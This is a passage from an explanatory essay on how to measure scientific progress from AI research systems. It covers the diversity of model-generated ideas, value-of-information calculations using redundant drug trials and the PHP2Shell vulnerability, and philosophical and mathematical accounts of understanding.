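A batch of ideas could be almost as broad as the human literature and still consist mainly of repeats, so a 7.5 percent difference in breadth is compatible with a repetition rate of 95 percent. This is because breadth measures how far ideas spread, rather than how many different ideas there are, which is measured by U. If 100 different ideas each appear ten times, 90 percent of the resulting 1,000 ideas are repeats. Yet the copies lower the average distance between pairs by less than 1 percent, because only 9 of the 999 other ideas are copies of any given one.

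Tang and Yang also measured novelty by each idea's distance from its starting papers. The average distance was 0.322 for machine ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work. Only 10.5 percent of the machine ideas had a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 percent had a method absent from them. Many of those methods may be common elsewhere, since five papers are a tiny part of any literature. The low figure for questions is more informative, because a question had to differ from only five papers to count as new, and about nine in ten did not.

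In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared the kinds of ideas that people and models have. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications, and identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model to propose a new idea. An AI annotator then sorted every human and machine idea by its motivation and its method, with seven categories for each.

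The models proposed connecting things far more often than people did. Between 47.1 and 64.2 percent of their ideas started from the claim that some methods, findings or fields were disconnected and needed to be connected, compared with 12.1 percent of the human ideas. Methods that combine or unify existing approaches made up 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the machine ideas and 5.1 percent of the human ones. People were much more likely to replace one faulty part of a method, or to separate two things that earlier work had mixed up.

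Chen and colleagues use normalised entropy to measure how evenly ideas are spread across seven categories. The score is 1 when ideas are divided evenly among all seven and 0 when they all fall into one. For motivations, human ideas scored 0.926 and the nine models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising 7 to the power of the score gives an equivalent number of equally popular categories, which is about 6.1 for people and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models.

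The task may account for some of this, since asking a model to find gaps across a handful of papers encourages it to propose a connection. The preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings, but every version began with a small set of papers. The human ideas also had advantages, because they came from finished, peer-reviewed papers and the researchers could draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. A fairer comparison would use the ideas researchers write on the first day of a project, but these are rarely published.

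Two ideas in the same category can also be very different. A bridge between two theories of ageing has little to do with a bridge between two kinds of battery model. Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence of repetition when two models worked from the same papers. The ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different companies, had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other. Their similarity to the human idea was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.78 for DeepSeek.

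### Better prompts, mixed models and stronger models

The evidence partly supports the objection that all of these results depend on the model and the prompt, and that better choices would reduce the repetition.

The prompt affects how varied a model's ideas are. Of the 35 prompts that Meincke and colleagues tried, the best told the model to list 100 short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then write the descriptions. The average similarity between ideas fell from 0.377 with the basic prompt to 0.255, almost as low as the students' 0.243. Part of that drop may have come from running the best prompt on a newer version of GPT-4. Telling the model to be Steve Jobs lowered the similarity only to 0.368, and giving it a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming raised it to 0.387.

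The best prompt's advantage was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and had practically disappeared after about 750. If the prompt had given the model 4,700 ideas to choose from instead of 3,700, its advantage should have lasted much longer. Both totals are extrapolations from runs of about 1,200 ideas, so the extra 1,000 ideas may not exist.

More variety can also reduce quality. Meincke and colleagues give the example of a pill that makes college students healthy, good-looking and smart, which differs from most product ideas because nobody can make it.

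Mixing models also helps if the ideas they produce most often differ. If two models can each produce 200 ideas and 100 of those are the same, together they can produce 300. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, about a third of the way from the overall machine figure of 0.554 to the human figure of 0.599. Running different research systems had almost the same effect, at 0.572.

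Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. They returned to products for college students and compared 200 student ideas from 2021, before most people had access to language models, with 200 from GPT-4. Potential customers preferred the machine ideas, and 35 of the 40 ideas that most interested buyers came from GPT-4. But they rated the machine ideas as slightly less novel, at about 36 to 37 percent on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 40.6 percent for the students' ideas. Si and colleagues' reviewers had rated machine ideas as more novel, so that result does not hold for every kind of idea or judge. The studies agree on variety, since GPT-4's ideas were again more alike than the human ones.

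Terwiesch and colleagues then tried several ways to increase variety. Pooling ideas from different companies' models, assigning random personas and adding random design constraints all helped, in some cases raising variety almost to the human level. Generating more ideas also helped. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, its coverage of the range of possible products rose without levelling off and came close to human coverage. Some parts of that range that students had explored remained hard for the models to reach.

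This seems to conflict with Si and colleagues' total, which leveled off at 200, but the tasks were very different. "A product for students under $50" leaves room for thousands of ideas, while "a prompting method that reduces bias" is much narrower. Terwiesch and colleagues also measured coverage of a range, which can keep growing even when most new ideas are near-copies of old ones. We can't tell from either result what would happen with 100,000 product ideas.

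The evidence that stronger models produce more varied ideas is weaker. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models gave more varied product ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. But in Tang and Yang's study, the narrowest ideas came from GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model, with a breadth of 0.518. The other four were small open-weight models. Because of its cost, GPT-5.4 was tested only on starting papers from 2022, where human breadth was 0.585, but its shortfall was still larger than any other model's. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and the larger one always had the narrower range of motivations. Longer reasoning narrowed the range further. Qwen3-8B proposed a bridge 71.1 percent of the time with its thinking mode on, up from 49.7 percent.

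None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Given the mathematics those models have produced, we shouldn't assume they have the same limits. Still, greater general ability may not reduce repetition. Ding and colleagues cite critics who blame the loss of variety on training that rewards models for the answers people prefer. A model that gets better at predicting the preferred answer may well give it more often.

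The students' pool combined the work of about 50 individuals, and one student who had to invent 1,000 products would surely start repeating ideas too. Comparing one model with a crowd is therefore an unfair test of creativity, but it is close to what happens when thousands of laboratories replace their own brainstorming with the same few models.

Some repetition is also useful. Kornish and Ulrich found no support for the hypothesis that rare ideas are better than common ones. In five of their ten tests, ideas that closely resembled more of the others received significantly higher ratings, and the other five tests showed no significant difference. When several people independently think of the same product, many customers may want it. Fifty copies from one model are much weaker evidence of demand, because they may all repeat the same mistake.

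The most successful remedy in Terwiesch and colleagues' study was to have people identify needs that no product had met, then have an AI system propose solutions. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that machine ideas usually bring new methods to old questions. It also suggests a better use for Si and colleagues' 4,000 draws. If each topic has 200 reachable ideas, making all 4,000 draws on one topic yields 200 distinct ideas. Making 200 draws on each of 20 topics yields about 126 per topic, or roughly 2,500 in total if the topics don't overlap. The twelvefold increase comes entirely from covering more topics, since the model and the number of draws are the same.

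## Decision-relevant findings

A count of distinct new ideas gives a better laundry hamper the same weight as a better vaccine. One way to compare their importance is to ask what people would do differently if they knew about each. *The Value of Information in War* credits this approach to Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who worked out in 1966 how to put a value on reducing uncertainty before a decision.

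The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after learning a finding, minus the expected value of the best choice without it:

V = E[max_a E(u_a | k)] − max_a E(u_a)

Here a is a choice, u_a is how good the outcome of that choice is, k is what the finding turns out to be, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen. A finding is decision-relevant if V is above zero for a choice somebody actually faces.

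### A treatment to adopt or reject

A hospital has to adopt or reject a new treatment. Its doctors think there is a 60 percent chance that the treatment would save 30 extra lives a year and a 40 percent chance that it would cause 20 extra deaths. Adopting it would save 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 lives a year on average, compared with 0 for rejecting it, so without more evidence they should adopt it. A perfect trial would let them adopt it only if it works, which would save 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 lives a year on average. The trial is therefore worth 18 − 10 = 8 lives a year.

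All of that value comes from the bad result. If the treatment works, the doctors do what they would have done anyway. If it does harm, which has a 40 percent chance, they avoid 20 deaths, so the trial saves 8 lives in expectation. Yet the bad result lowers the number of lives they expect to save from 10 to 0. This is why Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns against the common shorthand that defines the value of information as the change in expected value after learning something.

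Real trials are sometimes wrong. If a trial gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, adopting the treatment only after a positive result is worth 0.54 × 30 − 0.04 × 20 = 15.4 lives, so V falls to 5.4. Suppose this trial is positive and someone proposes an identical second one. If the second is also positive, the doctors adopt the treatment. If it is negative, the two results cancel out and the doctors are back at 60 percent, where they would still adopt it. The second trial is worth nothing because neither result could change the choice, yet it would count as a full paper.

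This unit therefore passes the copying test without a separate deduction for repeats, and it already accounts for importance. Splitting one finding into three papers adds nothing either, as long as the same people read all three. The unit is difficult to use because somebody has to supply the probabilities and value the outcomes. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the definition straightforward but says that applying it to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

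### Sixty-four trials of one drug

Human researchers have often kept studying a question after the answer was clear. Aprotinin is a drug that surgeons used to reduce bleeding, mainly in heart operations. In 2005 Fergusson and colleagues pooled 64 randomised trials of it from 1987 to 2002, adding them in order of publication and recalculating the result each time. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) reports that by the twelfth trial, in 1992, the estimated odds of needing a transfusion with the drug had settled at about a quarter of the odds without it. The other 52 trials changed that estimate little.

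Many later teams seem not to have known what others had done. On average, they cited only a fifth of the relevant earlier trials. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* reports that this share fell from a high of 33 percent to 10 percent among the most recent trials, and that none of the trial reports cited the 1994 and 1997 systematic reviews.

Kim and Hasford describe an even larger case. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, reduces deaths from heart attacks. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, 93 percent of the total, and the estimate hardly changed. But the analysis showing that the answer was clear by 1973 appeared only in 1992. A doctor in 1980 who had not seen the trials added together could reasonably have been unsure. Another trial might have changed that doctor's mind, but adding up the existing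 trials would have done the same without recruiting more patients.

Repeating a trial also harms the patients who get the worse treatment. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* identified 775 redundant trials in mainland China among patients with a severe type of heart attack, and estimated that they led to 1,091 extra deaths. But *Accumulating Research*, a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 running totals of trial results, includes some in which later trials overturned a promising early result, so a repeat can be very valuable while it is still unclear which treatment is better.

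Whether the 52 later aprotinin trials were redundant may depend on the outcome chosen. They may have been redundant as evidence on bleeding, but bleeding matters mostly because it can kill, and Rosén (2009) argues in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* that they were not redundant as evidence on survival. Rosén examined the 51 randomised trials behind a 2007 estimate of the drug's effect on deaths. Only seven were designed to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference.

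A much larger trial called BART then compared aprotinin with two alternative drugs in high-risk heart surgery. *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery* reports that 6.0 percent of the aprotinin patients died within 30 days, against 3.9 and 4.0 percent of the patients given the other two drugs. That is about 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The manufacturer took aprotinin off the market.

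David Henry, who co-wrote the 2007 estimate, replied to Rosén that an updated analysis still found no excess deaths when aprotinin was compared with a placebo or no treatment. The excess appeared only in comparison with the alternative drugs. Both results can be true because choosing between aprotinin and nothing is a different decision from choosing between aprotinin and another drug, and a finding can be very useful for one decision and useless for the other. The decision changed again in 2012, when the European Medicines Agency judged BART unreliable and recommended allowing aprotinin for some bypass patients.

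### Twelve work-years and three changed results

Systematic reviews, which gather all the relevant studies on a question and usually pool their results, are the usual remedy for redundant trials, but they often take more than a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, a system that uses language models to do much of the work. In tests, it picked out 96.7 percent of the articles that belonged in a review, compared with 81.7 percent for the standard method with two human reviewers. It then took two days to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for especially rigorous reviews. Cao equates this with about 12 work-years.

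*Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that that figure assumes one year per review. It probably overstates the saving, because otto-SR did only two of the big tasks and did not design the reviews, search for the studies or write up the results, as Justin Clark of Bond University points out in a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025). A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* omits the two days and the 12 work-years, and adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy.

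Both versions report that Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. With those included, two of the updated reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Statistical significance did not change in the other nine.

| What is counted | Total for the 12 reviews |
|---|---|
| Work-years, at one year per review | 12 |
| Eligible studies beyond the original total | 50 |
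| Reviews whose statistical significance changed | 3 |

The 12 work-years would have been the same however many results had changed. But three is only a rough count of changed decisions. A result can become significant because its probability of arising by chance drops from 5.1 to 4.9 percent, which is no reason to treat a patient differently. A result can also stay significant while the estimated benefit shrinks so much that the side effects outweigh it. To count changed decisions directly, someone would have to ask the doctors who use these reviews what they now do differently.

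Updating the nine reviews whose results didn't change wasn't a waste of effort, because nobody knew beforehand which results would change. V is an average over possible results, so the value of each update was roughly a one-in-four chance of a changed result multiplied by the value of such a change. With only twelve reviews, however, the true share of updates that change a result could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent.

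### Two flaws in PHP

Two findings can sometimes prompt more people to act than several hundred papers. PHP is a programming language that runs around 70 percent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, a security firm called Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that gives an intruder control of a machine running PHP. The attack relied on two flaws that had been in the code for more than a decade. A small group spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

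The PHP team released the fix on 21 October. *The bug AI found* (MindLounge, 2026) reports that authorities in Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic took some of their websites offline that day. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026).

By late October the feared wave of mass attacks had largely not happened, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry had overreacted. A quiet week does not settle that question, partly because the shutdowns and updates may have caused it. The response should be judged by what operators could expect at the time. If a day offline costs a site $10,000 and a break-in costs $1 million, going offline is the better choice whenever it removes more than a 1 percent chance of a break-in.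 An operator who faced a 0.1 percent chance would have spent $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000. Both kinds of operator probably existed, and the finding was worth much less to those at lower risk.

#### Values that do not add up

The PHP case also shows a problem with adding up the values of separate findings. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that security researchers had already found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. The 2024 discovery changed no decision at the time, so its value looked like zero. A method of attack would also be worth nothing without a bug to attack. Together, the bugs and the method emptied government websites, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

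For the hospital too, adding up the values of separate trials can understate their combined value. After one positive trial, a second trial alone is worth nothing, but a second and a third together are worth about 0.8 lives a year, because two negative results would reverse the choice. Adding overstates the value of duplicates. If two teams independently give the hospital the same perfect answer, each answer is worth 8 lives on its own, but the hospital gains 8 in total, not 16.

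The remedy is to value the whole batch at once, by comparing the decisions people would make with all of a system's findings to those they would make with none. This gives a usable P for the year but not a fair ranking of individual findings, which makes the unit harder to use for awarding grants.

#### Findings that do harm

For a single careful decision-maker, V can never be negative, because free and correctly understood information at worst leaves the choice unchanged. This no longer holds when an opponent learns the same thing. Suppose attackers who know about a flaw can break into half of the sites that still have it. If the finders keep the flaw secret and attackers have a 1 percent chance of discovering it themselves, the expected share of sites broken into is 0.5 percent. If the finders publish it with a fix and 95 percent of sites install the fix in time, attackers break into half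 of the remaining 5 percent, or 2.5 percent of all sites, which is five times as many. Publishing is safer only when the chance of independent discovery is above 5 percent.

In the PHP case that chance was probably high. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix. Pearlman dates the main leaks to the day before the fix and the morning of its release, so somebody outside the group may already have known. Harm is a reason to subtract what opponents gain from what everyone else gains. The formula allows this, but a count of papers or verified results does not, because it can only go up.

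### Whose decision it is

The value of a finding depends on what the decision-maker already believes. The perfect trial in the hospital example is worth very different amounts to doctors who start from different beliefs:

| Initial belief that the treatment works | Value of a perfect trial (lives a year) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 60% | 8 |
| 95% | 1 |

Doctors are most uncertain at 50 percent, but the trial is worth most at 40 percent, where adopting and rejecting are equally good. This fits Andrew Vazsonyi's argument, recounted in *Information Systems in Management Science*, that the value of information does not depend only on how much uncertainty it removes.

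Attitudes to risk also affect the choice of measure. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility (how much the person values the outcome) from the most that the person should pay for the information. These measures can rank findings differently for someone who dislikes risk, and the paper advises against using expected utility gain to compare information across different decisions when risk attitude is important.

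So a finding has no single value to the world in lives or dollars. This is a limited problem, because anyone reporting a gap ratio already has to specify a group of experts, and with this unit they can specify a decision-maker instead. A national committee that writes treatment guidelines is a good candidate, since it faces known choices and could write down its beliefs before it sees the evidence. But a value calculated for that committee would be of little use to a patient with a rare allergy.

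### Research with no decision in view

Most basic research doesn't answer a question that any decision-maker is asking. Measured in decision-relevant findings, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth close to nothing today, and many people would conclude from this that the unit is wrong. The usual reply is that such research has option value, which is the benefit of already having a finding if a decision ever depends on it. For example, mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages.

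Option value is little help in choosing between two theorems, because the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If a theorem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving some future decision by $1 billion, it is worth $1 million now, before any discount for the wait. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and at the second figure the theorem is worth $10,000.

Cheap machine research also limits option value, because having a result in advance is worth no more than the cost of getting it when needed plus any loss from waiting. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 cost an average of about $200 each in tokens. If a system could prove a needed theorem overnight for that price, already having the proof would be worth little more than $200 plus the loss from one night's delay, even if the decision that depended on it were worth $1 billion.

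The ceiling doesn't apply to a five-year drug trial, which no one can order overnight. It also doesn't apply to results that nobody would think to request, which are probably the best argument for basic research. An engineer can't ask for a theorem from a branch of mathematics that doesn't exist yet. The unit gives no usable number for such work, and a funder who relied on it alone would stop paying for pure mathematics.

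### Trusting a finding without following it

In this unit, comprehension does not require anyone to follow the derivation. The people who updated their websites in October did not need to understand how the attack on PHP worked, because warnings from the PHP team and national security agencies gave them good grounds to believe that it did. C is the value of the findings that decision-makers had grounds to trust and took into account. The grounds can be a proof checker's certificate, a replication, or a second check by people, as with otto-SR's discrepancies.

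A correct finding has no value for a decision if the people deciding don't trust it enough to change what they do. Suppose the hospital's trial is right 90 percent of the time, but the doctors believe it is right only 60 percent of the time. A negative result would lower their estimate of the chance that the treatment works from 60 to 50 percent. They would still adopt the treatment, because adopting is the better choice when that chance is above 40 percent. A negative result would change their decision only if they believed the trial was right at least 69 percent of the time.

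Trust alone isn't enough, however, and a survey of it would be a poor measure of C, because people can trust a source for bad reasons. *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* (Soares-Weiser, 2026) cites a YouGov report in which 31 percent of people trusted information from AI assistants, rising to 49 percent among regular users. Regular use may teach people where an assistant is reliable, or it may just make them comfortable with it. Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's chief executive, also cites a study of five popular chatbots that judged half of their answers to medical questions problematic.

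Decision-makers can also raise C by choosing what to look at. At 12 reviews every two days, otto-SR could redo 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. If a quarter of them changed, as in the Cochrane sample, and all the changes mattered equally, P would be 375. A committee that could consider 50 reviews a year and picked them at random would see about 12.5 of the changed ones, so G = 375/12.5 = 30. If the software listed the changed reviews first, all 50 reviews the committee considered would be changed ones, and G would fall to 7.5.

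If the machine also made the decisions, patients could benefit from all 375 changes without waiting for the committee. Somebody would still have to choose u, the value placed on each outcome, because V depends on it. A system whose only goal was to reduce transfusions would have picked aprotinin over no treatment, and the 64 trials would have supported that choice. BART's main purpose was also to compare bleeding, but the people running it stopped it early because too many patients on aprotinin were dying. A machine could do the same if its goal included deaths, but its designers would have to anticipate every outcome that might matter.

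## Understanding as the thing to be counted

A hospital can act on a finding that none of its doctors could explain, and a count of decision-relevant findings includes it just as if they fully understood it. Many researchers expect more from science than findings people can act on. Philosophers have long disagreed about what improves when science makes progress, and each of their main answers implies a different thing to count.

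### Four accounts of progress

Dellsén's *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* compares accounts of progress as accumulated knowledge, solved problems, closeness to the truth and increased understanding. Each account has to explain cases like the history of atomic theory. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford found the nucleus, and Niels Bohr limited the electrons to fixed energies. Each theory improved on the one before, but all four were false. A count of true theories would therefore show no progress from Dalton to Bohr.

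Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that progress is the accumulation of knowledge. To know something, a person must believe it, be right about it and have good grounds for it. Bird accounts for false theories of the atom by counting the true claims that follow from them, such as Thomson's claim that atoms contain negatively charged particles. Bird's best-known example is the French scientist René Blondlot, who thought he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, but relied on observations that were arguably known to be unreliable. N-rays don't exist, but if they did, Blondlot would have been right by luck, and Bird thinks we would still deny that he had advanced science. Rowbottom (2010), in *What scientific progress is not*, replies that unjustified beliefs can be progressive.

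Knowledge is hard to use as a unit because so much of it is trivial. Researchers who measured and classified billions of grains of sand on a beach would learn billions of new things. Bird agrees that this would be very little progress, but replies that his account "says nothing about the rate of progress". Calculating a gap ratio requires that rate.

Larry Laudan counts the problems a theory solves, weighted by importance, and subtracts the difficulties it leaves or creates. Bohr's theory explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not, so it scores higher. Bird objects with the case of Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If Oresme had invented a false theory to explain this, he would have solved a problem by the standards of his time, even though goat's blood does not split diamonds.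 Laudan accepted that progress need not bring theories closer to the truth, because he thought scientists could tell whether they had solved a problem but not whether a theory was true.

Solved problems are also hard to count, and they fail the splitting test as badly as verified results do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) points out that calculating the orbit of Mars with Newton's mechanics can count as one solved problem or as infinitely many, since the same calculation gives the planet's position at every moment.

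Ilkka Niiniluoto measures progress by truthlikeness, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a theory matches the complete truth. This suits the atom, because a false theory can be closer to the truth than an earlier one. Nobody has the complete truth to compare a theory with, so scientists would have to estimate the score:

ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a complete description of how the world might be. Tr(T, Cᵢ) is the score that theory T would have if that description were true, and Pr(Cᵢ | E) is the probability of the description given the evidence E. The expected score is the sum of their products. Tambolo (2011), in *Scientific Progress, Verisimilitude, and Evidence*, uses the difference between the actual and the expected score to answer Bird, arguing that a lucky true belief can be real progress even though the evidence gives no reason to think so.

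David Miller objects that the score depends on the language used to state the theories. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A says cold, rainy and windy, which is wrong on one point out of three. Forecast B says cold, dry and still, which is wrong on all three. The same weather can be described by three other questions. Is it hot? Does the rain match the heat (hot and rainy, or cold and dry)? Does the wind match the heat (hot and windy, or cold and still)? The true answer to each is yes. Forecast A now gets all three wrong, and forecast B gets only one wrong. Anyone who rejects these questions as unnatural has to explain which language is the right one for measuring truth.

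Dellsén argues in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. The paper supports this with Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein derived the motion from the theory that heat is the movement of molecules, which many physicists still doubted. He also wrote that he had too little information to judge whether this was the motion people had observed. He arguably knew neither that the theory was true nor that the effect was real, but his explanation was a major advance. Conversely, someone who learns that births outside Berlin's hospitals have risen along with the local stork population gains knowledge, but can't explain or predict anything with it.

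Dellsén's account doesn't require good grounds, so Blondlot would have made progress if his theory had, by luck, correctly explained something. Dellsén accepts this and compares him to a sprinter who takes drugs and really is faster, though we may disapprove of the method. The comparison is weaker for machine output. A stopwatch can confirm that the sprinter has improved, but if a system produces 1,000 explanations and 100 are correct, readers without evidence can't tell which 100 to use. Dellsén also admits that it is hard to see how anyone could measure an increase in understanding.

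### Thurston and the printout of primes

Thurston's own work led him to a similar view. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he rejected the idea that mathematicians make progress in units of theorems, writing that "what we are producing is human understanding." *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes the passage in which Thurston compares counting theorems to the mistake of printing out the first 10,000 primes.

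The printout would contain about 49,000 digits, all of them correct. A program of about a hundred characters can produce it, and could produce the next 10,000 primes just as easily. Someone who read every page would still not know why there are infinitely many primes, or why they become rarer among larger numbers. The comparison is exaggerated, because theorems are more varied than entries in a list of primes, but it shows how a count of correct statements can grow without anyone understanding more.

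Thurston also described how his own theorems had driven people out of a field. As a graduate student he quickly proved several dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and students stopped taking it up. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the decline on his papers, which only readers with a particular background could follow, and on a system of credit that left newcomers with few theorems to claim. He later spent more time explaining ways of thinking, and held back proofs so that others could find them.

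This is one person's recollection, and the field may have shrunk for other reasons too. But if he was right, P and C are not independent. Suppose 20 experts each absorb 5 results a year and a prolific newcomer raises output from 200 results to 400. If everyone stays, G rises from 2 to 4. If half the experts leave, C falls from 100 to 50 and G rises to 8.

### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises the goal each time it would reward the wrong thing. People could meet the original goal with false proofs, so someone has to verify the proofs. A verified proof may be impossible to follow, so someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians may still ignore a clear paper, so the goal must also require that they digest and accept it, which publication is supposed to achieve. Finally, the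 result has to enter the standard theory of the subject, where mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and teach it to students.

The five stages are generation, verification, exposition, publication and entry into the standard theory, which Tao calls canonicalisation. He considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one that AI can do least to speed up.

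Tao also warns that a proof can be too well written. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI systems often make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with notes he made as a frustrated young reader, and writes that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. How quickly people read a proof is therefore a poor measure of how well they understand it.

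Without changes to policy and culture, Tao expects proofs to pile up between the stages. Five stages have four such handovers, and he predicts a queue at each. A hypothetical field shows how the queues interact:

| Stage | Proofs the field can handle per year | Yearly growth of the queue before it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,000 | – |
| Verification | 400 | 600 |
| Exposition | 100 | 300 |
| Publication | 60 | 40 |
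| Standard theory | 10 | 50 |

If proof assistants raised verification to 1,000 results a year, the queue for verification would stop growing. The queue for exposition would then grow by 900 a year instead of 300, and still only 10 results a year would enter the standard theory. In this field G is 2.5 if comprehension means verification, and 100 if it means entry into the standard theory.

Gangloff (2026) objects in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that the stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation passed through all of them, but its most original step came earlier, when he saw that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be a mathematical object. Collas makes a related point about definitions, which determine what theorems a field can state. A count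 that starts with proofs does not measure such insights or definitions separately.

### Checking and digesting the Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is a useful test case because its counterexample is easy to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

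Collas dates the refutation to 20 July 2026 and credits it to Levent Alpöge, who used the AI model Fable. A person can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant, confirming that it is constant, and finding two inputs with the same output. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that output back to both inputs. A formal verification appeared in the Archive of Formal Proofs the same month. In a July post titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

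Counted in verified results, machine output and human comprehension both rose by one almost immediately, because any mathematician with a computer could confirm the answer. But confirming it doesn't explain why such a map exists, whether it belongs to a larger family, or what extra condition would make the conjecture true. Collas reports that mathematicians soon began asking what they could learn about the statement from the counterexample. He compares a refutation to pruning a branch that grew in the wrong direction, which doesn't show where to look next.

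Collas takes a second example from the ten results that OpenAI published in August, a proof that a non-sofic group exists, meaning a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Most experts already expected this, so they learned little from the answer itself. Within days, someone asked on the website MathOverflow what the key new ideas in the proof were. OpenAI had published an account of how the model reached the result, but Collas points out that readers had no author to question about it.

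### Understanding as compression

Some researchers have tried to measure understanding without asking anyone to explain anything. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) sums up his view as "Understanding is compression!" He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the facts. The shorter the program is compared with the facts, the better the theory. A program that merely prints a stored list of the facts explains nothing, because such a program always exists.

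Fanelli (2019), in *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, turns a similar idea into a score called K:

K = [n_Y H(Y) − n_Y H(Y | X, τ)] / [n_Y H(Y) + n_X H(X) − log p(τ)]

Y is the set of facts to be explained, and n_Y is how many there are. H(Y) is the uncertainty about each fact in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. H(Y | X, τ) is the uncertainty that remains after someone applies the theory τ to the input data X. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that the explanation removes. The bottom adds the size of the facts, the size of the input data (n_X H(X)) and the length of the theory (−log p(τ)).

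K is also the product of two simpler numbers, k and h. The first, k, is the share of the uncertainty that the explanation removes. The second, h, falls as the explanation gets longer relative to the facts.

Suppose a lamp is on for half of 1,000 hours, and we want to explain which hours. Each hour carries one bit of uncertainty, or 1,000 bits in total. The rule "on in every odd-numbered hour" might take 20 bits to state and needs no input data. If it is always right, K = 1,000/1,020 = 0.98. A complete list of the hours is also always right but takes 1,000 bits, so K = 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

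| Explanation | Length in bits | k | h | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule, always right | 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Complete list | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Short rule, right 90% of the time | 20 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

A rule that is right 90 percent of the time scores only 0.52, because its random errors leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each hour. The complete list scores nearly as much, although by Chaitin's standard it explains nothing. A score near 0.5 can therefore come from memorisation alone.

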